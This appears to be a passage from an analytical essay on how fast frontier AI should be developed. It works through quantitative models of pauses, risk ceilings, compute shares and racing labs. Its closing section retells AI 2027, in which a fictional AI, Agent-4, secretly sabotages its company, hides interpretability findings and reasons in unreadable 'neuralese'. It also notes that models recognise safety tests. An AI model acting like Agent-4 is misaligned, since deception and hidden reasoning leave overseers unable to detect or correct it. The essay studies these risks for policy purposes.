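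r = b / (b + k)

The length of the wait also depends on the starting risk. If that is 20 percent, an assumption chosen here for the arithmetic, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7 years | 0.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 29 years | 0.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 79 years | 9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | None | 20 percent |

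The best wait is longest when progress is slow but not very slow. Fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, while very slow research gives people little reason to wait, even though the launch is then at its most dangerous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds the same pattern in a more detailed model, except that if the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice is never to launch.

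Bostrom's waits are much shorter, mostly less than ten years, because he counts the people who would die of ordinary causes during the wait. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left, and assumes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. The yearly background risk is then a person's 2.5 percent chance of dying instead of humanity's 0.1 percent chance of extinction. With launch risk starting at 20 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, expected lifespan is longest if people wait about eight months, compared with 29 years in the table. Both calculations use the same rate of safety research, so two planners who agree on that rate could still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

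In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations, which the forum version describes as a topic for future work. One critic in the LessWrong discussion objects that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it loosely in favour of acceleration. A reply defends the narrow view as one component of a more complex ethical position. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his models do not on their own imply particular policy recommendations.

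### Slowing down when research adds nothing

If safety research adds no knowledge, slowing down only adds state hazard, as in the earlier example of a lab working at half its pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a similar argument about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that stagnation is also dangerous once risky technology exists, although earlier work often treated it as perfectly safe. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero, because faster growth can bring protective technology sooner and makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety.

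This is weaker support for racing to build AI than it may seem, because the 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner concerns a "sector-neutral acceleration", which favours no kind of technology over another. An AI race could speed up capabilities more than safety research.

One policy in Gan's scenario cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute and raises safety research to 25 percent, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. This slowdown raises the risk of catastrophe only if safety research achieves very little. If safety research is useless, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 80 percent. But if safety research has a quarter of its fitted productivity, the policy lowers the probability to about 60 percent.

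A slowdown near the end is much riskier. Another policy requires the lab to do its research with an older model, 21 months behind the frontier in Gan's main version. This delays progress most near the end, when the lab's newest models are most dangerous. If safety research is useless, the policy raises the risk to about 92 percent. Even at half the fitted productivity, a version of the policy that allows the same year of delay raises the risk by about 6 percentage points.

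These results assume that the danger of each step forward does not depend on speed. *Existential Risk and Growth*, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), considers what happens if hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Faster growth then adds risk of its own, so the safest speed is finite.

For example, suppose that at the current pace state and step hazard are each 0.60 a month, and that step hazard is proportional to the square of the pace. At half the pace, a month's progress takes two months. State hazard then adds up to 1.20, and step hazard to 0.30, because its monthly rate is a quarter as high but lasts twice as long. The total is 1.50, compared with 1.20 at the current pace. If state hazard were instead 0.15 a month, slowing down would cut the total from 0.75 to 0.60. So even if the research done in the extra time is useless, the case for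 a slowdown depends on how much of the hazard comes from moving quickly.

In Gan's scenario, a pause can lower risk even without safety progress if compute keeps growing. After a 12-month pause, the lab has four times as many chips and can do capability research twice as fast with the same model. It therefore finishes the takeoff period only 5.2 months late and spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. If the lab pauses at the very start, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster research afterward subtracts 0.201, so the risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent. In the table of four rates, which holds compute fixed, the same pause without safety progress raises the risk to 76 percent.

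The benefit disappears for pauses that start after month 12.8, because the lab then has a more dangerous model while it waits. It may also disappear if moving fast makes each step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused during an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. A five-point gain that comes only from catching up quickly is a poor reason to pause, because the catch-up may be the most dangerous part.

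### Learning early or learning late

An early pause is most valuable if the research done during it still protects people when much stronger models arrive. Bengio and colleagues reported that newer models are more likely to recognise safety tests, so the tests may lose their value. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note a similar limit on AI control, a set of methods for using models safely even if they are misaligned. Most researchers in that field accept that the methods work only up to a certain level of capability.

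Gan represents poor transfer by letting knowledge fade as capability advances. In one version, half the knowledge from the start of the takeoff period remains at the end. If the lab pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, it gains about 2.23 units of knowledge, which divides the later hazard by 9.3. If half of that knowledge fades, the remaining 1.12 units divide the hazard by only about 3.

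If safety knowledge fades, or if research yields more as models improve, there is reason to pause later, closer to the models that need protection. Gan calculates the best starting date for the pause under each assumption. The calculations assume that compute keeps growing, but that after the pause the lab uses only enough of it to repeat the original path, so it does not catch up. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

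| Yield at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge left at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

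A long wait before pausing is justified only if research productivity rises and knowledge fades. By month 9.2, the lab has covered about 18 percent of the capability scale. Gan's formulas imply that research is then about 22 percent more productive than at the start. They also imply that about 57 percent of its results survive to the end, compared with 50 percent of the earliest results. Pausing then therefore gives the final model nearly 40 percent more knowledge than pausing at the start. The lab gives up little protection by waiting, because only about 6 percent of the full-speed hazard comes before month 9.2.

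The month chosen for the pause matters less here than how well knowledge transfers. Pausing immediately instead of in the best month raises the risk by at most about 3 percentage points, while losing half the knowledge raises it by 12 to 16. Timing matters more if the takeoff period lasts 36 months. In that case, with a tripling yield and half the knowledge lost, the best time to pause is month 26.1, and pausing immediately leaves the risk about 6 points higher.

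Bostrom argues that safety research will progress fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then examine the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Before that, they can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He expects safety progress to be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years, and very slow after that. For a wide range of starting risks, the best plan in his model is to reach AGI and then pause for a few months or a small number of years before deploying it. In some cases, the best plan also includes speeding up development before AGI to reach this period sooner.

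The extra time also allows more testing. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5 percent or an 80 percent risk. Passing one test lowers the probability that it has the higher risk from 50 to about 17 percent. If the possible risks are instead 10 and 20 percent, passing lowers that probability only to 47 percent. Such a test can reveal a very dangerous system but does little to show whether a fairly safe one is safe enough. The results are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a system fails.

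Bostrom's advice to pause late conflicts with Gan's main result, and much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about the risk from an undeployed AI system. In Bostrom's basic model, the AI risk comes from launching the system, so researchers can study it beforehand without adding to that risk. In Gan's scenario, the final system has a state hazard of 0.60 a month even with the safety knowledge gained by then, so studying it for a month would carry a risk of nearly 45 percent. The case for a late pause therefore depends on whether a lab can contain its strongest system well enough to study it safely.

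### The safety range and the capability frontier

In Joe Carlsmith's model, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, the safety range is the highest level of capability that a developer can build or deploy safely, and the capability frontier is the level the developer has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, and capability research raises the frontier. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range.

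Suppose the safety range is at level 4 and rises by one level a year, while the frontier is at level 3 and rises by two. The frontier catches up after one year. If safety research stops producing results, it catches up after six months, and the developer must then stop for good or accept the danger. If the safety range keeps rising by one level a year, slowing the frontier to the same rate keeps development safe indefinitely. Developers also need risk evaluation to measure the two levels, and capability restraint to stop or slow down in time.

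Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens safety research by removing developers' restraint. Much of the field develops tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a warning from such a test does little good if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping. Competition also gives companies a reason to move both human researchers and AI labour from safety to capabilities.

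They argue more generally that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for safety work before the next one replaces it. Other things being equal, researchers will have made less safety progress by the time each new level of capability arrives.

Under Gan's equations, if development went twice as fast at every stage and safety research continued at its usual monthly rate, the lab would finish with half as much knowledge. It would also spend half as long with each model, which lowers state hazard. With the hazards of unprotected models unchanged, the risk would rise from 75 to about 87 percent, because the lost protection outweighs the shorter exposure.

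Supporters of racing answer that alignment research depends on strong models, a point Anthropic also made in 2023, so slowing AI would also slow alignment research. In the extreme case where safety research also went twice as fast, the lab would know as much as usual at every level of capability but have half the exposure, and the risk would fall to about 65 percent. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether safety research advances with calendar time or with capability. Gan's main version and EleutherAI's model differ on the same point.

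The truth is probably between these cases. Stronger models help with some safety work, but people still need time to run long experiments and check the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many protections are not technical. Governments need time to pass laws and reach agreements, and institutions need time to adapt. Better AI may help with some of this, but it cannot speed up legislation as much as coding. Extra time could therefore be useful even if technical safety research made no progress, though neither Gan's nor Carlsmith's model includes that benefit.

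### How a pause can backfire

The calculations so far assume that everyone observes the pause and resumes development as planned. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, some of which would reduce the amount of useful safety research. Developers might continue in secret or move to countries that take less care. A national security exemption could shift the work to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. Badly designed rules might keep safety staff busy with paperwork, and AI companies that felt threatened might sideline researchers who warn of danger.

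If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Unheeded warnings can have a similar effect if no catastrophe follows. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, which would make progress more explosive afterwards. A temporary pause could also become permanent, or governments could build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause.

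Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and some make others less likely, since a pause that countries secretly break is unlikely to become a permanent ban. He also acknowledges that a campaign for a pause might do some good even if it fails, for instance by attracting money for safety research.

Faster safety research makes a larger chance of a failed pause tolerable. Suppose that a failed pause would raise the risk from 75 percent to an illustrative 90 percent. A successful year's pause at Gan's fitted rate leaves a 40 percent risk, so attempting one would lower the average risk if the chance of failure was below 70 percent. At half the fitted rate, success leaves a 57 percent risk, and the chance of failure would have to be below about 54 percent. If research produced nothing and compute stood still, even a perfectly observed pause would slightly raise the risk.

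## Rules that must hold when the rate is unknown

A year's pause can cut the risk of catastrophe by more than half or raise it slightly, depending on how productive safety research is. A regulator has to write its rules before anyone knows how productive that research is.

Gan studies a regulator that makes two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard rate. The second is a deadline, which requires every level of capability to arrive no more than a set number of months later than it would at full speed. The deadline covers every level because a rival could overtake the leading lab at any of them, so a lab that falls far behind early has missed the deadline even if it later catches up. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every safety productivity the regulator can't rule out. The hardest case is the lowest of these values, which Gan calls the productivity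 bound.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a post of August 2026, is the source of both promises. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The group spent about a week on its proposals and calls them tentative. It offers four options:

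- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve customers;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research;
- a lag on the models that companies use for AI research, which would have to be, say, at least nine months old;
- a cap on the risk each company may cause, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

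The group would start with the pause, which takes the least preparation, and treat it as a stopgap. It would then choose either the minimum shares or the lag, and move to the risk cap once outside assessors were ready.

Enforcing a minimum safety share is difficult because most research mixes safety and capabilities. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might also keep their real production code out of published experiments, which would make the safety results less relevant. The group would therefore begin with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

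The group most favours the risk cap if governments can run it well. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group concedes that a cap of 1 percent a month for each company is enormously high, since American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1 percent cap roughly matches a total risk of 40 percent spread over three companies and 18 months. If the takeoff period lasted 30 months, the same total risk would average about 0.6 percent a month for each company.

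Two arguments support the cap. Minimum compute shares add most of their time while models are still fairly weak, but the group wants that time later, when the danger is greatest and the models can help with alignment. A cap also rewards companies for reducing risk in other ways, such as using safer but less efficient designs or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But the cap depends on subjective judgments, so companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

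Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). By Gan's account, Amodei thinks slowing capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. He also thinks safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan replies that this is a reason for optimism but does not give regulators a number to rely on.

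The value of a second year of pause depends heavily on research productivity. In Gan's equation for a pause at the start of the takeoff period, with compute held constant, a second year at the fitted productivity lowers the risk from 40 to 18 percent. At half that productivity, two years lower it only to 41 percent, about the same as one year at the fitted rate. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead allows for only one year of pause.

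### What a ceiling and a deadline require together

In his scenario, Gan sets the ceiling on the hazard at 4.92 percent a month for all companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. He chose this value so that a lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling uses exactly the permitted 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity. If the lab works at full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling after 13.1 months.

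He then works out in four steps how productive safety research has to be for any rule to keep both promises.

1. The final model has to be under the ceiling. Without safety knowledge, its state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. A stock of knowledge S divides the hazard by e^S, so the lab needs S of at least ln 57, or 4.05. That is about 5.8 halvings.
2. Knowledge can grow only so fast. With all of its compute in safety research, the lab learns 2.74 times as fast as usual. At the fitted productivity that is 0.0861 × 2.74, or 0.236 units a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months.
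3. The lab therefore needs at least 4.05 / 0.236, or 17.2 months. If research is only a times as productive as in the fit, it needs 17.2 / a months.
4. The deadline leaves 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 of delay. The lab can meet it only if 17.2 / a is at most 30, which means that a has to be at least 0.57.

In symbols, the condition is

a ≥ ln(h₁ / c) / (σ × y × (T + L))

where h₁ is the final model's unprotected state hazard, c is the ceiling, σ is the fitted yield, y is the largest learning multiplier, T is the length of the takeoff period at full speed and L is the permitted delay.

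Below 0.57 of the fitted productivity, no rule keeps both promises. The lab can pause, slow down or do its research in a different order, but it still has to produce the same knowledge, and it can't produce it any faster. The regulator then has to relax one of the promises, unless somebody finds better safety methods or a way to make the final model less dangerous to begin with. The same formula shows how far each promise would have to give way:

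| Safety productivity | Shortest time to meet the 0.0492 ceiling | Lowest ceiling that 30 months could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted rate | 17 months | 0.002 a month |
| 0.57 of the fitted rate | 30 months | 0.049 a month |
| One half | 34 months | 0.08 a month |
| One quarter | 69 months | 0.48 a month |
| Zero | Never | 2.82 a month |

A small shortfall in productivity is fairly easy to accommodate. If productivity is one half, the deadline would have to move by about four months. If it is one quarter, the deadline would have to move by more than three years, or the ceiling would have to be ten times as high. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is useless, it can't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard.

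These minimum requirements are lenient because they assume the lab can spend all of its compute on safety for the whole period, leaving none for building the next model. They also leave out step hazard.

The result doesn't depend on the full-speed risk being 75 percent, as long as the ceiling falls with the risk. Gan reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25 percent and a ceiling of 0.0102 a month, and the limit is again 0.57. The limit falls to 0.50 if the takeoff period lasts 36 months, because the lab has more time to learn.

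Keeping the hazard at or below the ceiling also does not guarantee a low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than the risk at full speed. A lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling still runs a risk of 64.5 percent at the fitted productivity. A lab that does much of its safety research before it develops stronger models can have a much lower total risk, because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the time.

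### Learning first, then repeating the original path

To show that both promises can sometimes be kept, Gan constructs a policy he calls learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all of its compute into safety research and doesn't advance capability. It then develops AI exactly as it would have at full speed, but one year later.

Growing compute makes this practical. After a year, the lab has four times as many chips. At full speed, it would have started with half of its original chips on capability research, which is now one eighth of the total. The lab can repeat the original path with 12.5 percent of its compute and use the other 87.5 percent to keep learning about safety.

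The hazard is very low during the first year because the lab has only its initial model. It doubles when development resumes, since step hazard returns, and then climbs as the models become more capable. If research is 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, the hazard reaches the ceiling exactly at the last milestone. By then the lab has gained 1.96 units of knowledge from the year of learning and 2.78 during development. If research is any less productive, the hazard exceeds the ceiling under this policy.

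Most of the difference between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step hazard. When the lab takes the last step at full pace, the total hazard before protection is twice the state hazard, so the lab needs one more halving than the minimum calculation includes. This raises the requirement by 17 percent. Using some compute for development raises it by another 3 percent, and together these account for the 21 percent gap.

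Nobody knows whether a rule could meet both guarantees for values between 0.57 and 0.69. Gan neither proves that this is impossible nor gives a policy that works. He suggests that a stricter minimum that also counts step hazard could narrow the range.

The learn-then-replay policy relies heavily on full transfer of knowledge from the first model to the last. If half of the early knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff period, the policy needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, while the minimum is 0.49, so the fitted rate falls within the undecided range. Slower growth in compute matters less. If compute doubled every two years, the lab would need about 35 percent of it to repeat the original path. But because safety research has diminishing returns, the loss from sharing compute with development would rise only from 3 to about 11 percent.

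A simpler pause removes most of the risk but doesn't keep the hazard below the ceiling. If the lab moves only its idle research compute into safety for the first year and then returns to its usual 5 percent share, the total risk falls from 75 to 15 percent, but the hazard still exceeds the ceiling towards the end. Keeping it below would take a pause of about 17 months. A pause that starts after month 13.1 is too late, because the lab has already broken its promise by then. A regulator that judged policies only by the ceiling would therefore reject the one-year pause, even though it might approve the same pause if it judged by total risk.

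### What customers give up

Gan measures the loss from these policies by the value of the services that customers go without. The monthly value is proportional to the square root of the compute that serves customers times the quality of the models, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period. A policy can reduce this value by taking compute from customers or by delaying better models.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Loss over five years | Loss over two years | Risk at the fitted productivity |
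|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13 percent | 100 percent | 2 percent |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual safety share | 1.08 | 4.7 percent | 51 percent | 9 percent |
| Cheapest version for the fitted productivity | 1.00 | 4.1 percent | 52 percent | 8 percent |

The version that gives up the least customer service has a learning period of 7.5 months. During development, it allocates 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. A regulator can choose this version only if the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted rate. Evidence that raised the lower bound on productivity from 0.69 to 1, the fitted rate, would preserve about 9 percent of customer services over five years, even if safety research became no better, which is a reason to fund measurements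 of the rate.

The cheaper policy, however, reaches the ceiling exactly at the fitted productivity, so it fails if that estimate is even slightly too high. The more expensive policy leaves a risk of about 8 percent when productivity is only 0.69, and 2 percent at the fitted value.

The 13 percent loss also understates how hard the policy would be in practice, because customers would receive nothing for 30 months. A company would need another source of money to survive that long, and the model doesn't include its finances. The five-year loss is small because compute and model quality grow so fast that services over five years are worth almost 14 times as much as those over two. With a takeoff period of 36 months, customers would wait until month 48, and the same policy would lose 43 percent of five-year services.

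Gan doesn't convert the risk of catastrophe into lost services. The comparison treats the full-speed services as certain, although his scenario has a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe coming first.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

A risk ceiling fixes the hazard and lets the delay vary. If safety research turns out to be weak, the lab has to slow down more to stay under the limit. With the full-speed risk held at 75 percent, Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

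Pauses, minimum compute shares and lags fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain, because the pace of capability research in the model depends on chips and AI models, not on progress in safety research. A rule that causes a one-year delay at the fitted productivity of safety research still causes a one-year delay if that research achieves nothing, but the risk may then be much higher than the regulator expected. Gan compares the choice between fixing dates and fixing risk to the choice between prices and quantities that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974. A pollution tax fixes the price and leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a quota does the reverse.

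To see which rules are robust, Gan tests six of them in ten versions of the safety technology. The versions vary how productive research is, whether it improves with stronger models or more compute, how well knowledge transfers, whether safety work also advances capability, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. In each version, he adjusts every rule to use a year of delay, except the one that takes compute for safety work from customers, which causes no delay. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every version.

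| Rule | Main version | Worst of the ten | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 59 | 15 | 71 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 55 | 21 | 68 |
| Minimum safety share taken from customers | 29 | 7 | 44 |
| Pause, with research and safety compute moved to customers | 12 | 6 | 17 |
| Risk ceiling | 10 | −24 | 74 |
| Lag on the models used for research | 7 | −12 | 36 |

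(Fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. A negative number is a rise.)

The rules that put more compute into safety early lower the risk in all ten versions. The ceiling and the lag delay development mostly near the end, when waiting is most dangerous, so they help only if the late research is good enough. The ceiling does best in the two versions where safety research grows with compute or becomes more productive as models improve, the conditions the AI Futures Project has in mind when it argues for slowing down late. Even then, the ceiling beats minimum compute shares by less than 3 percentage points, and it does worse than they do in the other eight versions.

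This comparison is somewhat unfair to the risk cap in the post. Gan's lab runs at full speed until it reaches the cap and only then moves compute into safety. A company that expected to reach the cap could move compute into safety earlier, or use the safer designs and closer monitoring that the group hopes to encourage. The results are better evidence against waiting until the cap forces a lab to act than against caps in general.

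The two kinds of rule can also overlap. Gan tests a lab that always gives 50 percent of its compute to safety, about 8 percent to capability research and the rest to customers. In all ten versions, this split lowers the total risk, uses at most 11.5 months of delay and keeps the hazard below 0.50 a month. That ceiling is very loose. It is ten times the one in the main scenario, and a single month at that level would mean a 39 percent chance of catastrophe.

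Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also look for a rule that performs well in the worst case, but with a different unknown. In their model, people learn about an irreversible technology both by developing it further and by waiting. Developing it is risky because nobody can undo it, and waiting has a downside because people are impatient. Limiting development now preserves the option to stop later if the news is bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is robust to how the firm learns and to what it wants. It is also the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would not want to abandon it later.

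Waiting has value in their model because it can reveal that a technology is too dangerous to continue, whereas in Gan's model it has value because research makes the technology less dangerous. A speed limit that responds to evidence could therefore help a regulator that is willing to stop AI development altogether. Such a limit can't make the combination of a tight ceiling and a 12-month deadline work, because Gan's four steps apply to any path a lab might follow, including one that adapts along the way.

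Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In hindsight, they find it premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. By their reasoning, a pause can delay learning when much of it comes from development itself.

### Measuring the hazard and enforcing the rule

A ceiling works only if somebody can measure the hazard. Gan assumes that outside assessors can do this accurately. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that current outside assessments fall short. As an example, it cites a risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The report contains no quantitative risk estimates.

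Measurement errors raise the productivity needed for a guarantee. If assessors might report only half of the real hazard, the regulator has to halve the ceiling to be safe. Meeting the lower ceiling requires halving the final model's hazard once more, which raises the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.67 of the fitted value.

Rules on compute are easier to check because auditors can look at what the chips are doing, but auditors still have to distinguish safety research from capability research. In one of Gan's ten versions, a fifth of the safety compute also advances capability. In that version, minimum compute shares lower the risk by 59 points, the same as in the main version, while the ceiling raises it by 24 points. Companies might also respond to a limit on research by buying more chips, but in the model, compute grows at the same rate under every rule and the lab always obeys.

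The deadline is also a simplification, because it gives a foreign rival a fixed number of months to catch up when the rival's progress depends partly on what the leader does. The AI Futures Project expects China to need longer to catch up with a halted American frontier than the present gap suggests, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. If the American frontier slowed, China would have less to copy. Poor security would shorten the time, since a rival that steals the leader's newest model catches up at once.

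Feasibility depends noticeably on the length of the lead. With the ceiling unchanged, a six-month lead would raise the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.72, and an 18-month lead would lower it to 0.48.

### When competition sets the pace

In Gan's main model, a single lab follows the rule it receives. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan instead lets three labs choose their own pace. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three, but a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

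The labs then go much faster than they would if they chose one pace together. Consider a lab deciding whether to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the labs would accept it if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, which makes up for receiving their profits a month later. A lab in a race accepts it only if the hazard falls by 0.083, about 33 times as much:

- 0.0025 makes up for the later profits, as before.
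- 0.005 comes from the fact that each lab takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.
- 0.075 makes up for the lower chance of winning the prize.

The race lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. The pace that maximises the three labs' joint profits would extend the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. If a rival allowed only 12 months of delay, the best common pace would still leave a 47 percent risk with the usual safety share.

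Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half of their compute on capability research, so the large role of the prize is partly a result of that choice. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points, and the prize explains less than half of the gap on average. The model also can't reproduce the assumed race if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

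Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the slow common pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring.

Competition also affects how much the risk falls when safety research improves. With a yield a quarter higher than in the fit, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace. But because safer models make speed less dangerous, the labs raise their capability research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. They also speed up when the yield is a quarter lower than in the fit, putting all the compute that isn't reserved for safety into capability research, and the risk reaches 89 percent. A regulator that relies on measurements of safety productivity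 would therefore have to consider how the labs will respond to the same measurements.

For this reason, Gan criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab has as much to gain from racing as before. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if the labs also had to follow a common pace.

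In this model, only a binding common rule or complete openness slows the race to the coordinated pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of the shared frontier. Real companies publish late and keep some results private, so they keep part of their lead. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which would bring the regulator's deadline forward.

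## Narrative scenarios that include a safety breakthrough

Anyone who doubts Gan's rate of safety research can put a different number into his equations and see how the risk changes. Many popular scenarios are stories, which have no such number to change. The writer decides what researchers discover and when, which implies a rate. If a company has a dangerous AI in October and an aligned one in January, its researchers did all the necessary work in three months. A reader who finds that too fast can still test the story by working out which later events would not happen without the discovery.

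### Three months in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its research. By September 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person and is secretly working against the company. It does much of its reasoning in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of sabotage but no proof, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has a different ending for each result.

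In the "Slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain then changes its AI in several steps:

1. It cuts the shared memory that connects half a million copies of Agent-4, so the copies have to write to one another in English. Researchers collect the lies they find in these messages and use them to train a lie detector.
2. They question isolated older copies about their research and get contradictory answers. It emerges that Agent-4 has mostly solved the problem of reading a neural network's internal workings and has hidden the results. OpenBrain shuts it down.
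3. The company builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. Nobody trains it to make its reasoning look good, and software rewords the reasoning to disrupt any hidden code. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning.
4. Researchers try out many training methods and read the resulting models' reasoning to find out which of the intended goals took hold. By January 2028 they have a method that works, and they use it to build Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned.
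5. Safer-2 helps develop and oversee Safer-3, whose reasoning people can no longer read. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, by April.

The alignment work takes about three months from the vote, and the step from Safer-1 to Safer-2 takes only about one month. OpenBrain starts with roughly ten people experienced in aligning superhuman AI. It adds several dozen outside experts after the vote and hundreds more researchers in December.

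If aligning the AI means cutting its hazard a hundredfold, an illustrative figure, it would take about 53 months at Gan's fitted rate. OpenBrain's researchers do it in three months, about 18 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, they can work this fast because AI does most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, and if safety research sped up as much, three months would be worth 60 months of ordinary work.

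But the 20-fold figure describes progress in AI algorithms. If people still do 30 percent of the work in safety research, as in the earlier example, three months would yield at most ten months' worth of research. At Gan's rate, that would cut the hazard by a factor of about 2.4. The plot therefore requires that people hardly delay the research, even though OpenBrain keeps hundreds of them involved because it does not fully trust the AI.

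The ending also assumes that alignment survives each handover from one AI to the next. OpenBrain's strategy is to repeat the last step indefinitely, with each system overseeing a more powerful successor. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of preserving the right goals, the chance of preserving them through ten handovers would be about 60 percent. By Safer-4, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that the system is safe. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late. Bowkis and colleagues warned about this kind of undetected error in automated research, but in this ending the tests turn out to be right.

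### An ending chosen for its outcome

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the other ending, "Race", first, by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. They then went back to the vote and wrote what they thought would most likely leave people in control. They present this second ending as a forecast, their best guess at how humanity could muddle through with some luck, and do not recommend it as a plan. They concede that it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They add that several companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it.

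Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained the choice in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would lead to it. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. Lifland did not dispute the interviewer's statement that the team considered the race ending more likely, and he agreed that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should.

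Lifland also told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending in which two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They could not make one seem realistic, because a longer slowdown required geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to defend. This makes the three months weak evidence about how fast safety research can go. The team wanted a story that ended well, and the race with China allowed only a short delay, so they in effect set the rate of research to fit that delay.

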